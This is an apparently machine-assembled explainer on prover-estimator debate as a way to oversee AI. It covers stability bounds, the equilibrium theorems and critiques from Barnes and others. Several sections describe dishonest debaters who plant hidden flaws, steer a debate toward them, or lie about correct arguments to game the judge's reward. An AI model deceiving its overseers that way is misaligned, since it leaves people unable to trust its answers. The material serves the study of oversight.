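If the prover calls the estimate too high, the signs of the payoffs swap and its average payoff is again zero, even though the estimator never found the flaw.

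The joint distribution accounts for dependence between subclaims, as conditional answers did under the log score. If ten subclaims at 90% each were treated as independent, the claim would come out 35% likely, and a prover who had called the opening estimate of 0% too low would gain from the mismatch.

Requiring the prover to name a direction also matters. If the rules rewarded the prover for the size of the estimator's error in either direction, the prover would earn 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.18 per debate, just because the estimator was unsure.

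If the debate goes one level deeper, the prover breaks the chosen subclaim into ten parts. The estimator can give a 90% chance that all ten are right, and a 1% chance for each part that it is the only wrong one. The judge then rules on one part, which has an estimated 99% chance of being right, so the prover has a 99% chance of gaining 0.01 and a 1% chance of losing 0.99.

The estimator is penalized for misstating its beliefs, but not for ignorance. Suppose both debaters think a subclaim is 80% likely and the estimator says 81%. The prover calls this too high and gains 0.01 on average, whereas the squared-error rule gives a penalty of only 0.0001 for the same exaggeration. The payoffs are also noisier, so telling the difference from chance still takes about 6,400 rulings, compared with 25,600 under the squared-error rule. The penalty only works if the prover knows better than the estimator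 whether the stated probability is too high or too low.

A dishonest prover can exploit that dependence. Suppose the prover planted the mistake in the seventh subclaim and the estimator, unaware of this, gives each subclaim 90%. The prover can steer the debate to the seventh subclaim, call the estimate too high, and earn 0.9 for exposing the mistake they planted. This is about twice what the honest prover earned in the debate over the three studies.

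The commenter Gurkenglas asked Brown-Cohen and Irving about this case. Irving replied that the theory gives both debaters the same heuristics, which in practice means using the same model or similar ones. He thought that a prover could hide nothing from a similar estimator with access to the prover's thoughts or context. If the prover is a stronger or very different model, he expected there to be arguments that the prover can navigate but the estimator can't defend against. The protocol therefore also needs some guarantee that "B knows what A knows".

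### Estimates as good as the truth

In the ten-subclaim example, it was obvious what the estimator should say. For the general case, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any prover, some estimator of limited size gives probabilities that the prover can't tell from the truth.

To make this precise, imagine a test that sees a question with its subclaims, the estimator's probabilities, and one set of answers to the subclaims. The answers are either the true ones or a random draw from the estimator's probabilities, and the test returns a number between −1 and 1. Let x be the question with its subclaims, μ the distribution that such questions come from, g(x) the true answers and h(x) the estimator's probabilities. Then h is indistinguishable from g, up to δ, if every test f in a given family satisfies

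$$\left|\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu,\ z\sim g(x)}\,f(x,z,h(x))-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu,\ z\sim h(x)}\,f(x,z,h(x))\right|<\delta$$

The family contains every test that is quick to compute and calls the prover's algorithm only a few times. For example, if a collection of questions like the one about the giant function has the flaw in a different place each time, a test that counts false subclaims returns one whether it is run on the true answers or randomly drawn ones. A test that checks the seventh subclaim gets the answer "true" 90% of the time in both cases. A test that could predict the flaw's location could distinguish the two cases, but then the prover could predict the location too.

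This also covers a prover who planted the mistake. One test in the family checks the subclaim that the prover would steer towards. If that subclaim is always the false one, estimates of 90% fail the test badly. The estimator in the proof can run the prover's algorithm, so it can predict which subclaim the prover would choose and assign the doubt there.

#### Why the prover can't profit

The payoffs are also tests of this kind. In the last round, the prover's payoff is the gap between the truth and the estimate, measured in the direction the prover called. This payoff averages at most δ, because otherwise computing the prover's choice and call would be a quick way to tell the estimates from the truth, and no quick test can do that.

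In the consistency rounds, indistinguishability means that replacing the answers drawn from the estimator's probabilities with the true ones changes the prover's average profit by less than δ. The combining rule turns true answers about the subclaims into the true answer about the claim itself, so the remaining profit is the gap between that answer and the claim's estimate from the previous round. Indistinguishability in that earlier round keeps this gap below δ as well. The prover therefore gains at most 2δ per round, and the estimator can keep the total over all rounds within any chosen η by making δ small enough.

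That leaves only the first draw, which gives the prover $r^{d+1}$ about as often as the prover answers the question correctly. The prover can therefore get more than a tiny amount only by answering correctly.

#### How the proof builds the estimator

The construction uses online gradient descent, a method that improves a set of numbers through a series of small corrections.

1. Start by treating all combinations of true and false subclaims as equally likely.
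2. Look for a test in the family that tells the current estimates from the truth by at least δ.
3. Shift the estimates in the direction that reduces the difference, and adjust them so that they are still valid probabilities.
4. Repeat until no such test is left.

For the ten subclaims, the estimates start at 50% each. A test that checks the first subclaim averages 90% on the truth, so the correction raises that estimate, and similar corrections raise the others. If the estimates then treat the subclaims as independent, a test that checks whether all ten are true averages zero on the truth but 35% on draws from the estimates. Another correction fixes this mismatch. The process stops once the estimates reflect that one subclaim is false and that it could be any of the ten.

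A standard bound on gradient descent limits the number of corrections to a multiple of $2^q/\delta^2$. The finished estimator is in effect the list of these corrections, and applying the list to a new question doesn't require knowing the answer. As a circuit that can consult the prover's algorithm at every gate, the estimator has size

$$O\!\left(\frac{q\,2^{3q}\,n\,d^2}{\eta^2}\right)$$

where n is the length of the question in bits. The exponential term comes from writing out a probability for every combination of subclaims, so the theory treats q as a small constant.

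### The two theorems

Theorem 6.1 gives guarantees for both honest and dishonest provers. Let V be the prover's total payoff, A(x) the prover's answer to question x, and L(x) the correct answer.

**Completeness** needs two conditions, each of which must hold for all but a share γ of the questions. The honest prover must be able to answer the question and every subclaim that comes up, and the breakdown must be stable with bound ρ. Then, for all but a share 2γ of the questions, the honest prover can secure

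$$\mathbb{E}[V]\ \ge\ \frac{1}{\rho^{d+1}}$$

against any estimator, however powerful.

**Soundness** needs neither condition. For every strategy of the prover there is an estimator of the size given above that achieves

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}[V]\ \le\ \frac{P[A(x)=L(x)]}{\rho^{d+1}}+\eta$$

With ρ = 1.5 and one level, an honest prover can guarantee a payoff of at least 0.444. The right estimator limits a prover who answers half of the questions correctly to at most 0.222 plus η. Because soundness doesn't depend on stability, a dishonest prover can't get around this limit by choosing a fragile breakdown or filling it with subclaims that nobody can answer.

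The guaranteed payoff shrinks quickly as arguments become deeper or less stable. A majority vote in which two thirds of the items hold has a ρ of 4, so three levels of such votes guarantee the honest prover a payoff of 1/256. That is still a far stronger signal than an opponent's guesses may give in ordinary recursion with 99 items per claim. But this comparison is too favorable to prover-estimator debate because it leaves out the estimator's size, which has an exponential term of 2^297 at that width.

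Theorem 6.2 turns the payoffs into a statement about where training should end up. It uses a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy first, knowing that the other will respond as well as possible. Here the prover leads. Choose a tolerance ε, and set η to $\varepsilon/\rho^{d+1}$. Suppose that provability and stability each fail on at most a share $\varepsilon/\rho^{d+1}$ of the questions, and that the players are within less than the same amount of their best payoffs. Then

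$$P[A(x)=L(x)] > 1-5\varepsilon$$

In the debate over the three studies, setting ε to 1% makes $\varepsilon/\rho^{d+1}$ equal to 0.0044. An honest prover then has an expected payoff of at least 0.436. A prover who gets 10% of the questions wrong has an expected payoff of at most 0.409, which is 0.4 plus 0.0044 for η and another 0.0044 because the estimator's response may be slightly imperfect. Switching to honesty therefore gains at least 0.027, which is more than the theorem's slack, so being wrong 10% of the time can't be an equilibrium. Under the theorem, the limit is 5%.

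The same tolerance is much more demanding for the three levels of two-thirds majorities. The prover must know all the answers for all but one in 25,600 questions, and the breakdown must be stable for the same share of questions.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that developers could use the prover's average payoff to judge whether training has worked. If the prover can't find arguments that are stable and within its knowledge, its payoff should fall below the known threshold. But a high payoff is reassuring only if the estimator is close to its best response, because the prover can also get a high payoff against a badly trained estimator, whether or not the answers are right.

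### How much the guarantee is worth

An average over questions can hide failures concentrated in one topic. If the prover may be wrong on almost 5% of the questions, and 2% of the questions are about drug safety, every drug safety answer could be wrong without contradicting the theorem. The payoff in a single debate is even less informative, since a prover who hides one flaw among ten subclaims comes out ahead in nine debates out of ten.

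Li and colleagues, who include Brown-Cohen, criticise this reliance on averages. They also object that the estimator's winning strategy may depend on the prover's in a complicated way. Their own protocol uses random draws, and its guarantee holds for each question separately. A prover who gives a wrong answer loses with probability at least (1/ρ)^d, whatever strategy they use. If the claim about the three studies were false, at least two of them would be unsound, and a random draw would pick an unsound study at least two times in three.

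Honesty is also a dominant strategy in that protocol, meaning it is the best choice whatever the other side does. Li and colleagues think training can reach a dominant-strategy equilibrium much more reliably than a Stackelberg one. Their protocol covers the same stable arguments, so there is now little theoretical reason to prefer prover-estimator debate for those arguments.

The soundness proof establishes that a good estimator of limited size exists for any given prover, but not that training on debate payoffs will find that estimator, or find a new one each time the prover changes. Nobody can run the gradient descent used in the proof, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, because every correction compares the estimates with the truth, and working out the truth could take exponential computing power. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train a prover and an estimator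 with small language models, but the estimator's probabilities did not become reliably calibrated.

Even the limited size is large. For three studies, one level and a tolerance of 1%, the formula gives about 78 million times the length of the question, before any constant factor. That is acceptable in complexity theory, where only the rate of growth matters, but it is hard to reconcile with the everyday meaning of "comparable compute".

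The theory also assumes that the judge's rulings are correct. In a comment to Brown-Cohen and Irving, Charlie Steiner asked about people with a systematic bias, such as judging claims improbable when they have a negative tone. Even if the estimator tried to predict the biased rulings, the prover, who writes the subclaims, could word them so that those rulings contradict one another. The estimator would then lose either for disagreeing with the judge or for being inconsistent. Irving called this a big issue. He regards debate as a way of speeding up an enormous evaluation that would follow every branch of the argument, and biased judges could spoil that evaluation even if people had time to complete it.

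#### Correct arguments that earn too little

Now suppose that all ten parts of the giant function are correct, and the prover knows it. The claim still holds only if all ten subclaims hold. The designers set ρ to 1.5, as they did for the three studies, so an honest estimator would leave the prover with 0.444.

A dishonest estimator can do better by acting as if there were a hidden flaw. They open at 0% and say that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false, with each equally likely to be false. The prover gets nothing from the first draw, and the consistency round reveals no contradiction. In the last round, the judge confirms a subclaim that the estimator considered 90% likely, so the prover gets 0.1 and the lie saves the estimator 0.344 overall.

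This works because a chain of ten steps is too fragile for the chosen ρ. A 10% doubt about each step is enough to rule out the conclusion completely, but the judge rules on only one step and can penalize only the 10% doubt about that step. Raising ρ to 10 would remove the gain from the lie but also cut the honest prover's guaranteed payoff to 0.01.

Brown-Cohen and Irving say the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. If the only available argument for a true answer is fragile, the protocol doesn't reward lying about the answer, but it isn't guaranteed to reward the truth either.

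Irving explained in the comments that the provability condition exists partly to exclude a trick like re-encoding a fragile argument so that an error anywhere shows up everywhere, as in probabilistically checkable proofs. The encoded argument would appear to have plenty of independent evidence, but an honest prover has to know the answer to every subclaim, including the artificial ones that the encoding creates.

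### Barnes's objection

Beth Barnes, who led the human experiments that ran into obfuscated arguments, was impressed by the technical work but commented that it shouldn't substantially change anyone's view of whether such arguments are a problem for methods that break claims down. She also found the paper's title a bit misleading because it refers to "avoiding obfuscation". Irving replied "I agree with this!" and said his team hoped to run more debates with human participants and build datasets that probe for obfuscated arguments. He thought most experiments since the original ones had been too underpowered to detect the problem.

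Jacob Pfau, another researcher in the discussion, argued that if obfuscated arguments threaten only completeness, most people who know about the problem should significantly change their view of it. Barnes answered that she had always seen it as a problem of completeness, because a judge can easily get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She and Christiano had asked how to tell such arguments from honest ones that look the same, and she didn't think the new protocol solved their examples.

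The two versions of the ten-part function support her point. When one part is wrong, the estimator says that one of the ten is false and that it could be any of them. A dishonest estimator says the same when all ten are right, and gains from it. The protocol improves on ignoring every suspicious argument, since it rewards an honest prover for stable arguments without requiring anyone to judge which ones look suspicious. But it does not assure that reward to an honest prover whose argument is long and conjunctive, which was the case the original problem was about.

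Barnes sees two ways the problem might still be manageable. First, obfuscated arguments may rarely matter in practice. They may be hard to construct for an arbitrary claim, and she thinks it plausible that her own method for constructing them fails under fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is structured. Second, honest debaters may usually be able to find an argument that is both compact and stable. She suggests that the debaters in her physics experiments might have done better by drawing on more independent lines of evidence.

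The other possibility is a protocol that takes account of what the debaters could find. With the 617-digit number, for example, they could find a wrong lemma in the primality proof but not the range that contains a factor. A judge who could tell these cases apart could trust a large and fragile argument whenever the debaters would have spotted a flawed branch. Prover-estimator debate can't distinguish them, because ρ depends only on the combining rule and the answers to the subclaims. A chain of ten steps gets the same ρ whether a mistake in it would be obvious to both debaters or impossible for either to find.

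## Stability: how much the conclusion may depend on any few subclaims

The stability bound ρ determines how much reward an honest prover can count on in prover-estimator debate. For votes and chains, one line of arithmetic gives the smallest ρ that an argument satisfies.

### The definition

Let z* be the true answers to a claim's subclaims, and M the agreed rule that turns answers into a verdict. Now replace the true answers with random ones, z, so that each single answer is wrong with probability at most ε. In the July 2026 revision of their paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the breakdown ρ-stable if the verdict is then wrong with probability at most ρε:

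$$P[z_i\neq z_i^*]\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for every } i\quad\Longrightarrow\quad P[M(z)\neq M(z^*)]\le\rho\,\varepsilon$$

This has to hold for every ε and every joint distribution of the answers, so the errors may go together in whatever way does the most damage. (The K-Lipschitz condition in doubly-efficient debate is similar, but it doesn't allow for errors that go together like this.)

Suppose a drug counts as effective if more than half of 100 trials are sound and favour it, and 90 of them do. The verdict changes only if at least 40 of those 90 fail. If each fails independently with probability 5%, the chance of that is less than one in a trillion trillion. But an estimator can instead assign an 11.25% chance to exactly 40 of them failing together, with every group of 40 equally likely. Each trial still fails with probability 5%, because it belongs to four ninths of the groups. The verdict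 is then 2.25 times as likely to be wrong as any one trial is to fail. No estimator can make this ratio larger here, so ρ is 2.25.

### Bundles of errors

Brown-Cohen and colleagues observe that ρ-stability is the same thing as a bound on fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from the theory of how much of its input a computation has to read. A block is a set of subclaims, and it is sensitive if flipping all the answers in it changes the verdict. Give each sensitive block B a weight w of zero or more, so that the blocks containing any one subclaim weigh at most 1 in total. The fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight possible:

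$$\max \sum_{B} w_B \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{B\ni i} w_B\le 1\ \text{ for every subclaim } i$$

Suppose the estimator assigns probability ε times w to exactly the answers in B being wrong. The constraint then keeps the error on each subclaim at or below ε, and the total weight is the factor by which the estimator multiplies that error.

With three sound studies and a majority rule, the smallest sensitive blocks are the three pairs. Each study belongs to two pairs, so each pair can have weight 1/2, for a total of 1.5. Whole-number weights would allow only one pair, for a total of 1. *Certification complexity of Boolean functions* (2026) notes that this restriction gives ordinary block sensitivity. Ordinary block sensitivity would be the wrong measure for a debate, because an estimator can divide its doubt among overlapping pairs.

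The same number also has a meaning for whoever checks the argument. *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes two problems with the same answer, one about packing weight onto blocks and one about hitting them. In the hitting problem, the weights c go on the subclaims. Every sensitive block must contain a weight of at least 1, and the goal is to make the total as small as possible. No packing can weigh more than a hitting set, since

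$$\sum_B w_B\ \le\ \sum_B w_B\sum_{i\in B}c_i\ =\ \sum_i c_i\sum_{B\ni i}w_B\ \le\ \sum_i c_i$$

and the duality of linear programs guarantees that the best solutions are equal. Dividing the hitting weights by ρ gives probabilities that add up to 1. If a judge draws a subclaim with these probabilities, any set of errors that overturns the verdict contains the drawn subclaim with probability at least 1/ρ. Li and colleagues use exactly these probabilities for the opponent's random draws. A large ρ therefore lets a dishonest estimator spread its doubt thinly, and for the same reason makes spot checks less likely to hit a dishonest prover's errors.

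*On Block Sensitivity and Fractional Block Sensitivity* (2018) describes several related measures, whose values can differ widely for the same case. In the table below, a "good" item is sound and supports the claim. Every case except the chain requires more than half of its items to be good.

| Case | Single items that can overturn the verdict | Most non-overlapping blocks that can | ρ | Items to confirm for certainty |
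|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 studies, all good | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 100 trials, 90 good | 0 | 2 | 2.25 | 51 |
| 100 trials, 55 good | 0 | 11 | 11 | 51 |
| 99 papers, 50 good | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Chain of 10 correct steps | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare stability to the sensitivity analysis in a meta-analysis, where researchers drop each study in turn and see how much the overall result changes. That procedure corresponds to the first column of numbers. It doesn't distinguish 90 good trials from 55, because dropping any single trial changes neither verdict, but the verdict with 55 is almost five times as sensitive to errors that affect several trials at once.

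### Votes, chains and the guaranteed payoff

In a long list where a share a of the items is good, a majority vote changes once a share a − 1/2 of the list has gone from good to bad. Each bundle of errors uses up that much of the good items, so

$$\rho=\frac{a}{a-\tfrac12}$$

Li and colleagues give a ρ of 4 for a list where two thirds of the items are good. For example, if eight of twelve drug trials are good, any two failures among them end the majority, and the eight trials form four separate pairs. When a claim needs at least k good items and has m, ρ is m/(m − k + 1). The earlier case of twenty weak items needs twelve to get past even odds, so its ρ is 20/9, or about 2.2.

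A chain of q correct steps has ρ = q, since every step alone is a sensitive block.

Li and colleagues also relate ρ to the robustness condition of Chen and colleagues, under which a result stays the same when a small share of its answers change. If the result stays the same for changes to any share up to ε, ρ is at most about 1/ε. For example, if two thirds of the items are good, changing a sixth of the list can overturn the majority, so the bound is 6. The true value of ρ is 4 because the checker can skip the items that the prover has already conceded.

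An honest prover's guaranteed payoff at depth d is 1/ρ^(d+1), which the table gives for three levels of votes. In ordinary recursion, an opponent who must guess where a single flaw is finds it once in q^d debates. The last column is calculated from these two formulas.

| Share of good items | ρ | Guaranteed payoff at depth 3 | Subclaims per claim from which guessing gives a smaller gap |
|---|---|---|---|
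| 90% | 2.25 | 1/26 | 3 |
| Two thirds | 4 | 1/256 | 7 |
| 55% | 11 | 1/14,641 | 25 |

Prover-estimator debate guarantees a much larger reward gap than guessing does for wide, lopsided votes, but it has no advantage for chains. For chains with ten steps per claim, guessing gives a reward gap of 1/1,000, while prover-estimator debate guarantees only 1/10,000, because ρ equals q and the exponent in its guarantee is one higher.

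The comparison with guessing also favors prover-estimator debate because it assumes a single flaw, while a false claim about a lopsided vote contains many. Li and colleagues' random draws have a 1/64 chance of catching a wrong answer through three levels of two-thirds majorities, which is four times what prover-estimator debate guarantees.

### How a fragile argument protects a lying estimator

Brown-Cohen and Irving need stability because otherwise an estimator could lie about the main claim while being almost right about every subclaim. With the ten-part function, the judge's ruling penalized such an estimator by only 0.1, and the penalty shrinks with each further level.

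Suppose a correct argument has three levels of ten steps each, and the designers have set ρ to 1.5. Against an honest estimator, the prover would earn 1/1.5^4, or 0.198. A dishonest estimator gives the conclusion a 0% probability and says that exactly one of the ten top-level steps is false. Whichever step the prover picks, the estimator gives a 10% chance that exactly one of its ten parts is false. One level down, it gives a 1% chance that exactly one of the ten parts is false, so each bottom-level claim has an estimated probability of 99.9%. The judge confirms the claim the prover picks, and the honest prover earns 0.001.

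Now suppose one of the thousand bottom-level claims is false and neither debater can find it. An honest estimator gives the same probabilities as before. In 999 debates out of 1,000, the judge confirms a claim and the prover earns 0.001, as in the correct argument. In the remaining debate, the prover loses 0.999. Someone who watched only the debates would need about 3,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing a false claim, and until a false claim appears, the obfuscated argument looks the same as the correct one.

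The theorem's two conditions for completeness, stability and provability, exclude these arguments for different reasons. Stability depends on the true answers as well as on the combining rule. If all ten steps of a chain are correct, ρ is 10, so the stability condition fails even if the prover knows every answer. If only the seventh step is false, only flipping that step changes the verdict, so ρ is 1, the best possible value. An honest prover who knows the seventh step is false can therefore answer "no" and win. A prover who knows only that some step is false can't answer every subclaim, so the provability condition fails even though the breakdown is perfectly stable.

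So anyone who can identify a single error in a chain always has a good argument against it, and earning a reward for defending a chain is much harder.

### Close votes and decisive items

When 50 of 99 papers support a claim, ρ is 50, and a one-level debate guarantees the honest prover only 1/2,500. Li and colleagues consider it natural to restrict such arguments, and think people should be very suspicious of an argument that relies on fuzzy judgments at every step yet is highly sensitive to individual pieces of evidence.

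That seems right for a literature review, where a second reader would probably classify a few papers differently. It is less convincing where the items are clear-cut. For example, a committee vote of 50 to 49 settles whether a motion passed, and the judge may be able to look up every vote. A prover can sometimes find evidence that depends less on each individual vote, such as the signed minutes. If there is none, the prover gets no useful reward for giving the true answer, whichever protocol the designers use.

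In Li and colleagues' protocol, Alice states an answer for every subclaim, so Bob can calculate ρ from those answers and object to an oversensitive claim. In prover-estimator debate, the prover doesn't state such answers, and nobody rules on whether an argument is stable.

In the earlier list of one strong item and nineteen weak ones, the conclusion falls only if the strong item does. Every sensitive block therefore contains the strong item, so the blocks' total weight can't exceed 1, and ρ is 1. Surprisingly, this case is more stable by this measure than the one with twenty equal items, where the conclusion survives the loss of any eight.

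A small ρ guarantees that a checker who knows the combining rule has a good chance of finding whatever would overturn the conclusion. Despite its name, it doesn't guarantee that the conclusion survives the loss of an item. If one item is decisive, it is a bad place for a dishonest debater to hide a lie, because everyone will look there first. But the conclusion is then only as reliable as the judge's ruling on that item. If the judge is wrong about it 3% of the time, the verdict is wrong 3% of the time too, and stability doesn't reduce that error.

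#### Verdicts that are themselves probabilities

Close votes cause trouble partly because the answer must be yes or no. *Separating QMA from the QCMA Hierarchy via a Switching Lemma for Polynomials* (2026) defines fractional block sensitivity for rules whose output can be any number from 0 to 1. Each block's weight counts in proportion to how far flipping the block moves the output.

For the twenty equal items, let the verdict be the probability of the conclusion instead of a cutoff at even odds. The most damaging bundle for its size now has twelve items, which lowers the probability from 97% to 20%. That works out at

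$$\frac{20}{12}\times(0.971-0.204)\approx1.28$$

compared with 2.2 for the cutoff. For the 99 papers the change is much greater. If the verdict is the share of papers that support the claim, ρ falls from 50 to 1.

The same paper quotes a theorem that is useful for evidence that counts only in combination. If a rule is a polynomial of degree k in the answers, and its output always stays between 0 and 1, its fractional block sensitivity is at most

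$$\frac{\pi^2}{4}k^2$$

A rule of degree 2 can give credit for any pair of items, such as two letters with the same typewriter defect, but not for larger groups as such. Its ρ is at most 9.9, whether there are twenty items or two thousand. Credit for combinations doesn't have to make a case unstable, then, as long as the combinations are small. (A chain of q steps has degree q, so the theorem gives no useful protection there.)

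Neither debate protocol can use graded verdicts, such as 97%, without changes, because both assume that correct answers about the subclaims produce the correct yes-or-no answer about the claim.

### Wide or deep

The proved size of the estimator grows with the length of the list, although the value of ρ for a lopsided vote does not. With forty items under one claim, the exponential factor in that size, 2^(3q), is 2^120, or about 10^36.

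The prover can lower the factor by dividing the trials into eight groups of five and claiming that most groups hold up, where a group holds up if most of its trials do. No claim then has more than eight subclaims, and the factor falls to 2^24, about 17 million.

Grouping the trials makes the conclusion less stable. If all forty trials are good, a single vote has a ρ of 2. Grouping raises ρ to about 3.3, the product of 2 for the vote among the eight groups and 5/3 for the vote within each group. An estimator who denies the conclusion outright has to put a 50% doubt on each trial in the flat list, but only 30% in the grouped one. Twelve failures, three in each of four groups, can overturn the grouped verdict, while overturning the single vote takes twenty.

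Bad items make this worse. Suppose 36 of the 40 trials are good, and the four bad ones are split evenly between two groups. Those two groups hold by a margin of one trial, so their ρ is 3, and the protocol's single bound has to cover them. The guaranteed payoff drops from about 1/5 for the flat list to 1/27 for the grouped one. Grouping is still worthwhile because it makes the estimator smaller by dozens of orders of magnitude, but the tradeoff gets worse with each added level.

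Beth Barnes described the same tension in a comment to Brown-Cohen and Irving. She thinks the requirement on arguments combines stability with compactness, which trade off against each other, and that the important factor is how quickly exploring the tree of claims produces evidence about which debater is dishonest.

Random draws avoid most of this trade-off for votes. Bob can pick at random, with equal probability, among the items that Alice calls good without listing combinations, so forty or even four thousand items can stay under one claim.

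### The error in the 2025 theorem

The original preprint, from June 2025, defined stability differently. The estimator stated the probability of each subclaim given the answers to the ones before it, and stability limited the effect of errors in these conditional probabilities. The main theorem required ρ to be 1/2, so errors had to shrink as they passed from the subclaims to the main claim. Brown-Cohen and Irving illustrated this with an estimator who assigns each subclaim 90% probability and should then assign the main claim, say, 95%. Barnes read the definition as excluding every argument in which errors can accumulate, including any proof that needs all its steps.

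Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found an error in the main theorem and fixed it. They and Brown-Cohen later designed the protocol with random draws. The July 2026 revision replaced both the definition and the guarantee.

| | June 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the estimator states | Conditional probabilities, one subclaim at a time | A joint distribution over all subclaims |
| Errors that stability limits | Errors in conditional probabilities | Errors in marginal probabilities |
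| Required ρ | 1/2, for one chosen ε | Any value, for every ε |
| Ratio between successive payoffs | ε/8 | 1/ρ |
| Honest prover's guaranteed payoff | (1 − ε)/n | 1/ρ^(d+1) |
| Exponential factor in the estimator's size | 2^(2q) | 2^(3q) |
| Wrong answers at equilibrium | Below 4ε | Below 5ε |

No breakdown could meet the old requirement of 1/2 under the new definition. An estimator can always assign a 10% chance to every good item failing together. Each item then has a probability of 90%, and a claim that depends on them also falls to 90%, whereas the old requirement would keep it at 95% or higher. The smallest possible ρ is therefore 1 for any verdict that can change at all.

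The old definition didn't cover this lie. Once one item has failed, the estimator gives the next item a conditional probability of zero, an error of 100 percentage points, which is far outside the limit. But that error occurs in only one debate in ten. In the other nine, the first item holds and the estimator's later probabilities are all correct.

The revised theorem gives a weaker guarantee than the 2025 one. In the 2025 theorem, n was the length of the question, and the full argument could be n^c steps long, with depth and width set by formulas. For n = 1,000 and c = 3, it guaranteed a payoff of about 1/1,000 for an argument of a billion steps, in which an opponent guessing at random would find a single flaw once in a billion debates. The 2025 paper also gave a method for building arguments that met its condition, by voting among independent items of evidence. The revised theorem gives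 no guarantee in terms of length. The saving depends on the argument's ρ, and is large for a lopsided vote and zero for a chain. In exchange, designers can calculate ρ for a given rule and set of answers, and can see in advance how much they would lose by using a chain.

### Formal proofs and robust evidence

Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that questions will divide into those that a formal proof can settle and those that rest on robust empirical claims. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, so it doesn't matter that the conclusion depends on every step. Debate would then be needed only for the empirical claims, where evidence can accumulate and ρ can stay small.

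Some questions don't fit either side. Barnes's physics debates produced long chains of informal steps that no computer could check, and the arguments didn't survive the loss of a step. Jacob Pfau proposed a kind of question that looks even harder, which asks whether a certain textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X. The debaters can see the textbook's proof, but the judge can't. Checking proofs doesn't help, because a dishonest debater can offer a different proof that is also correct. The debaters have to argue about which proof would be natural or clear, and Pfau wasn't sure what independent evidence for that would look like.

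Empirical work can also be a chain. A social science project like the one in Li and colleagues' example involves many decisions and unstated rules, such as not calculating hundreds of subgroup statistics and then choosing the most surprising one to analyse. Breaking that rule can ruin the study, even if the rest is sound.

Suppose a study needs thirty such decisions to all be correct, and each is supported by a two-thirds majority of the relevant literature. The chain has a ρ of 30 and each vote has a ρ of 4, so an estimator can dismiss the whole study while doubting each paper by less than 1%. The prover's best response may be to change the argument. If the agent reruns the analysis under other reasonable choices and most of the results agree, the conclusion no longer needs all thirty decisions to be right, and the top level of the argument becomes a vote too.

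## Evidence that shares a source: correlation and independence

When an agent reruns an analysis under thirty reasonable sets of choices, all thirty runs use the same data. If the data came from a survey that sampled the wrong people, every run can give the same wrong answer, so thirty matching results may be no stronger evidence than one. The same is true of a hundred studies that share a dataset, an assumption or a statistical model.

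Checking single items doesn't reveal this. Suppose each item on a list has a 5% chance of being wrong. A judge who checks one item per debate finds an error in 5% of debates, whether the items go wrong separately or all together. The difference shows up only in pairs. If the errors are independent, two items from one list are both wrong in 0.25% of debates. If the items stand or fall together, both are wrong in 5%. The error correlation c places a list between these extremes:

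$$c=\frac{P(\text{both wrong})-p^2}{p(1-p)}$$

where p is the chance that a single item is wrong. Independent errors give a c of 0, and items that always fail together give a c of 1.

### Voting on shared evidence

Condorcet proved in 1785 that if voters are independent and each is more likely right than wrong, the probability that the majority is right rises toward 1 as voters are added. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 98% of the time.

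Voters who never influence each other can still make the same mistakes. A secret ballot stops one vote from affecting another, but every voter may have heard the same lying witness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and even shared surroundings, such as noise or heat, as common causes that correlate votes. (Items of evidence that copies of one AI model produce have most of these in common.)

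Condorcet's theorem requires the latest common cause of all the votes to be the truth itself, guilty or not guilty. In *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, Dietrich and List (2002) argue that in a courtroom it is usually the shared evidence instead, because the jurors all depend on what they saw at the trial. Adding jurors then gives a clearer picture of what the evidence suggests, but doesn't show whether that evidence is misleading.

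Suppose the evidence is misleading in one trial out of ten. Each juror is right 80% of the time when the evidence is good and 20% of the time when it is misleading. A single juror is then right 74% of the time, a majority of three 82%, and a majority of eleven 89%, but no jury, however large, gets above 90%. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) prove a general theorem of this kind, in which large crowds are "fallible but better than small groups".

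You can restore independence by treating each situation separately. Once you know that the evidence is misleading, you learn nothing more about one juror's vote from another's. But in that situation most jurors are wrong, and a jury of eleven reaches the right verdict only 1.2% of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the fundamental tension between independence and competence. Holding more shared facts fixed makes independence more plausible, but it makes it less plausible that voters do better than chance whatever those facts are. In a debate, a prover may be right that a hundred analyses are independent given the dataset, but still has to show that the dataset is sound.

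### When a second source is worth less

A related idea in the philosophy of science, the variety-of-evidence thesis, is that more varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly than less varied evidence (Hartmann and Bovens, 2001, *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis and the Reliability of Instruments*). The thesis has exceptions.

Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, consider an instrument that is either perfectly reliable, with probability r, or broken. A broken instrument answers at random and gives a positive report with probability a. You have two positive reports about the same prediction. They are stronger evidence if they come from two separate instruments than if they come from one, provided that

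$$(1-a)(1-r)<\tfrac12$$

The table gives the likelihood ratio of the two reports for the prediction.

| Chance the instrument works (r) | Chance a broken one reports positive (a) | Both reports from one instrument | One report each from two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 5 | 9 |
| 20% | 20% | 7.25 | 5.06 |

In the second row, a broken instrument rarely gives a positive report, so two positive reports from the same instrument are good evidence that it works. Taking the second report from a different instrument would lose that information.

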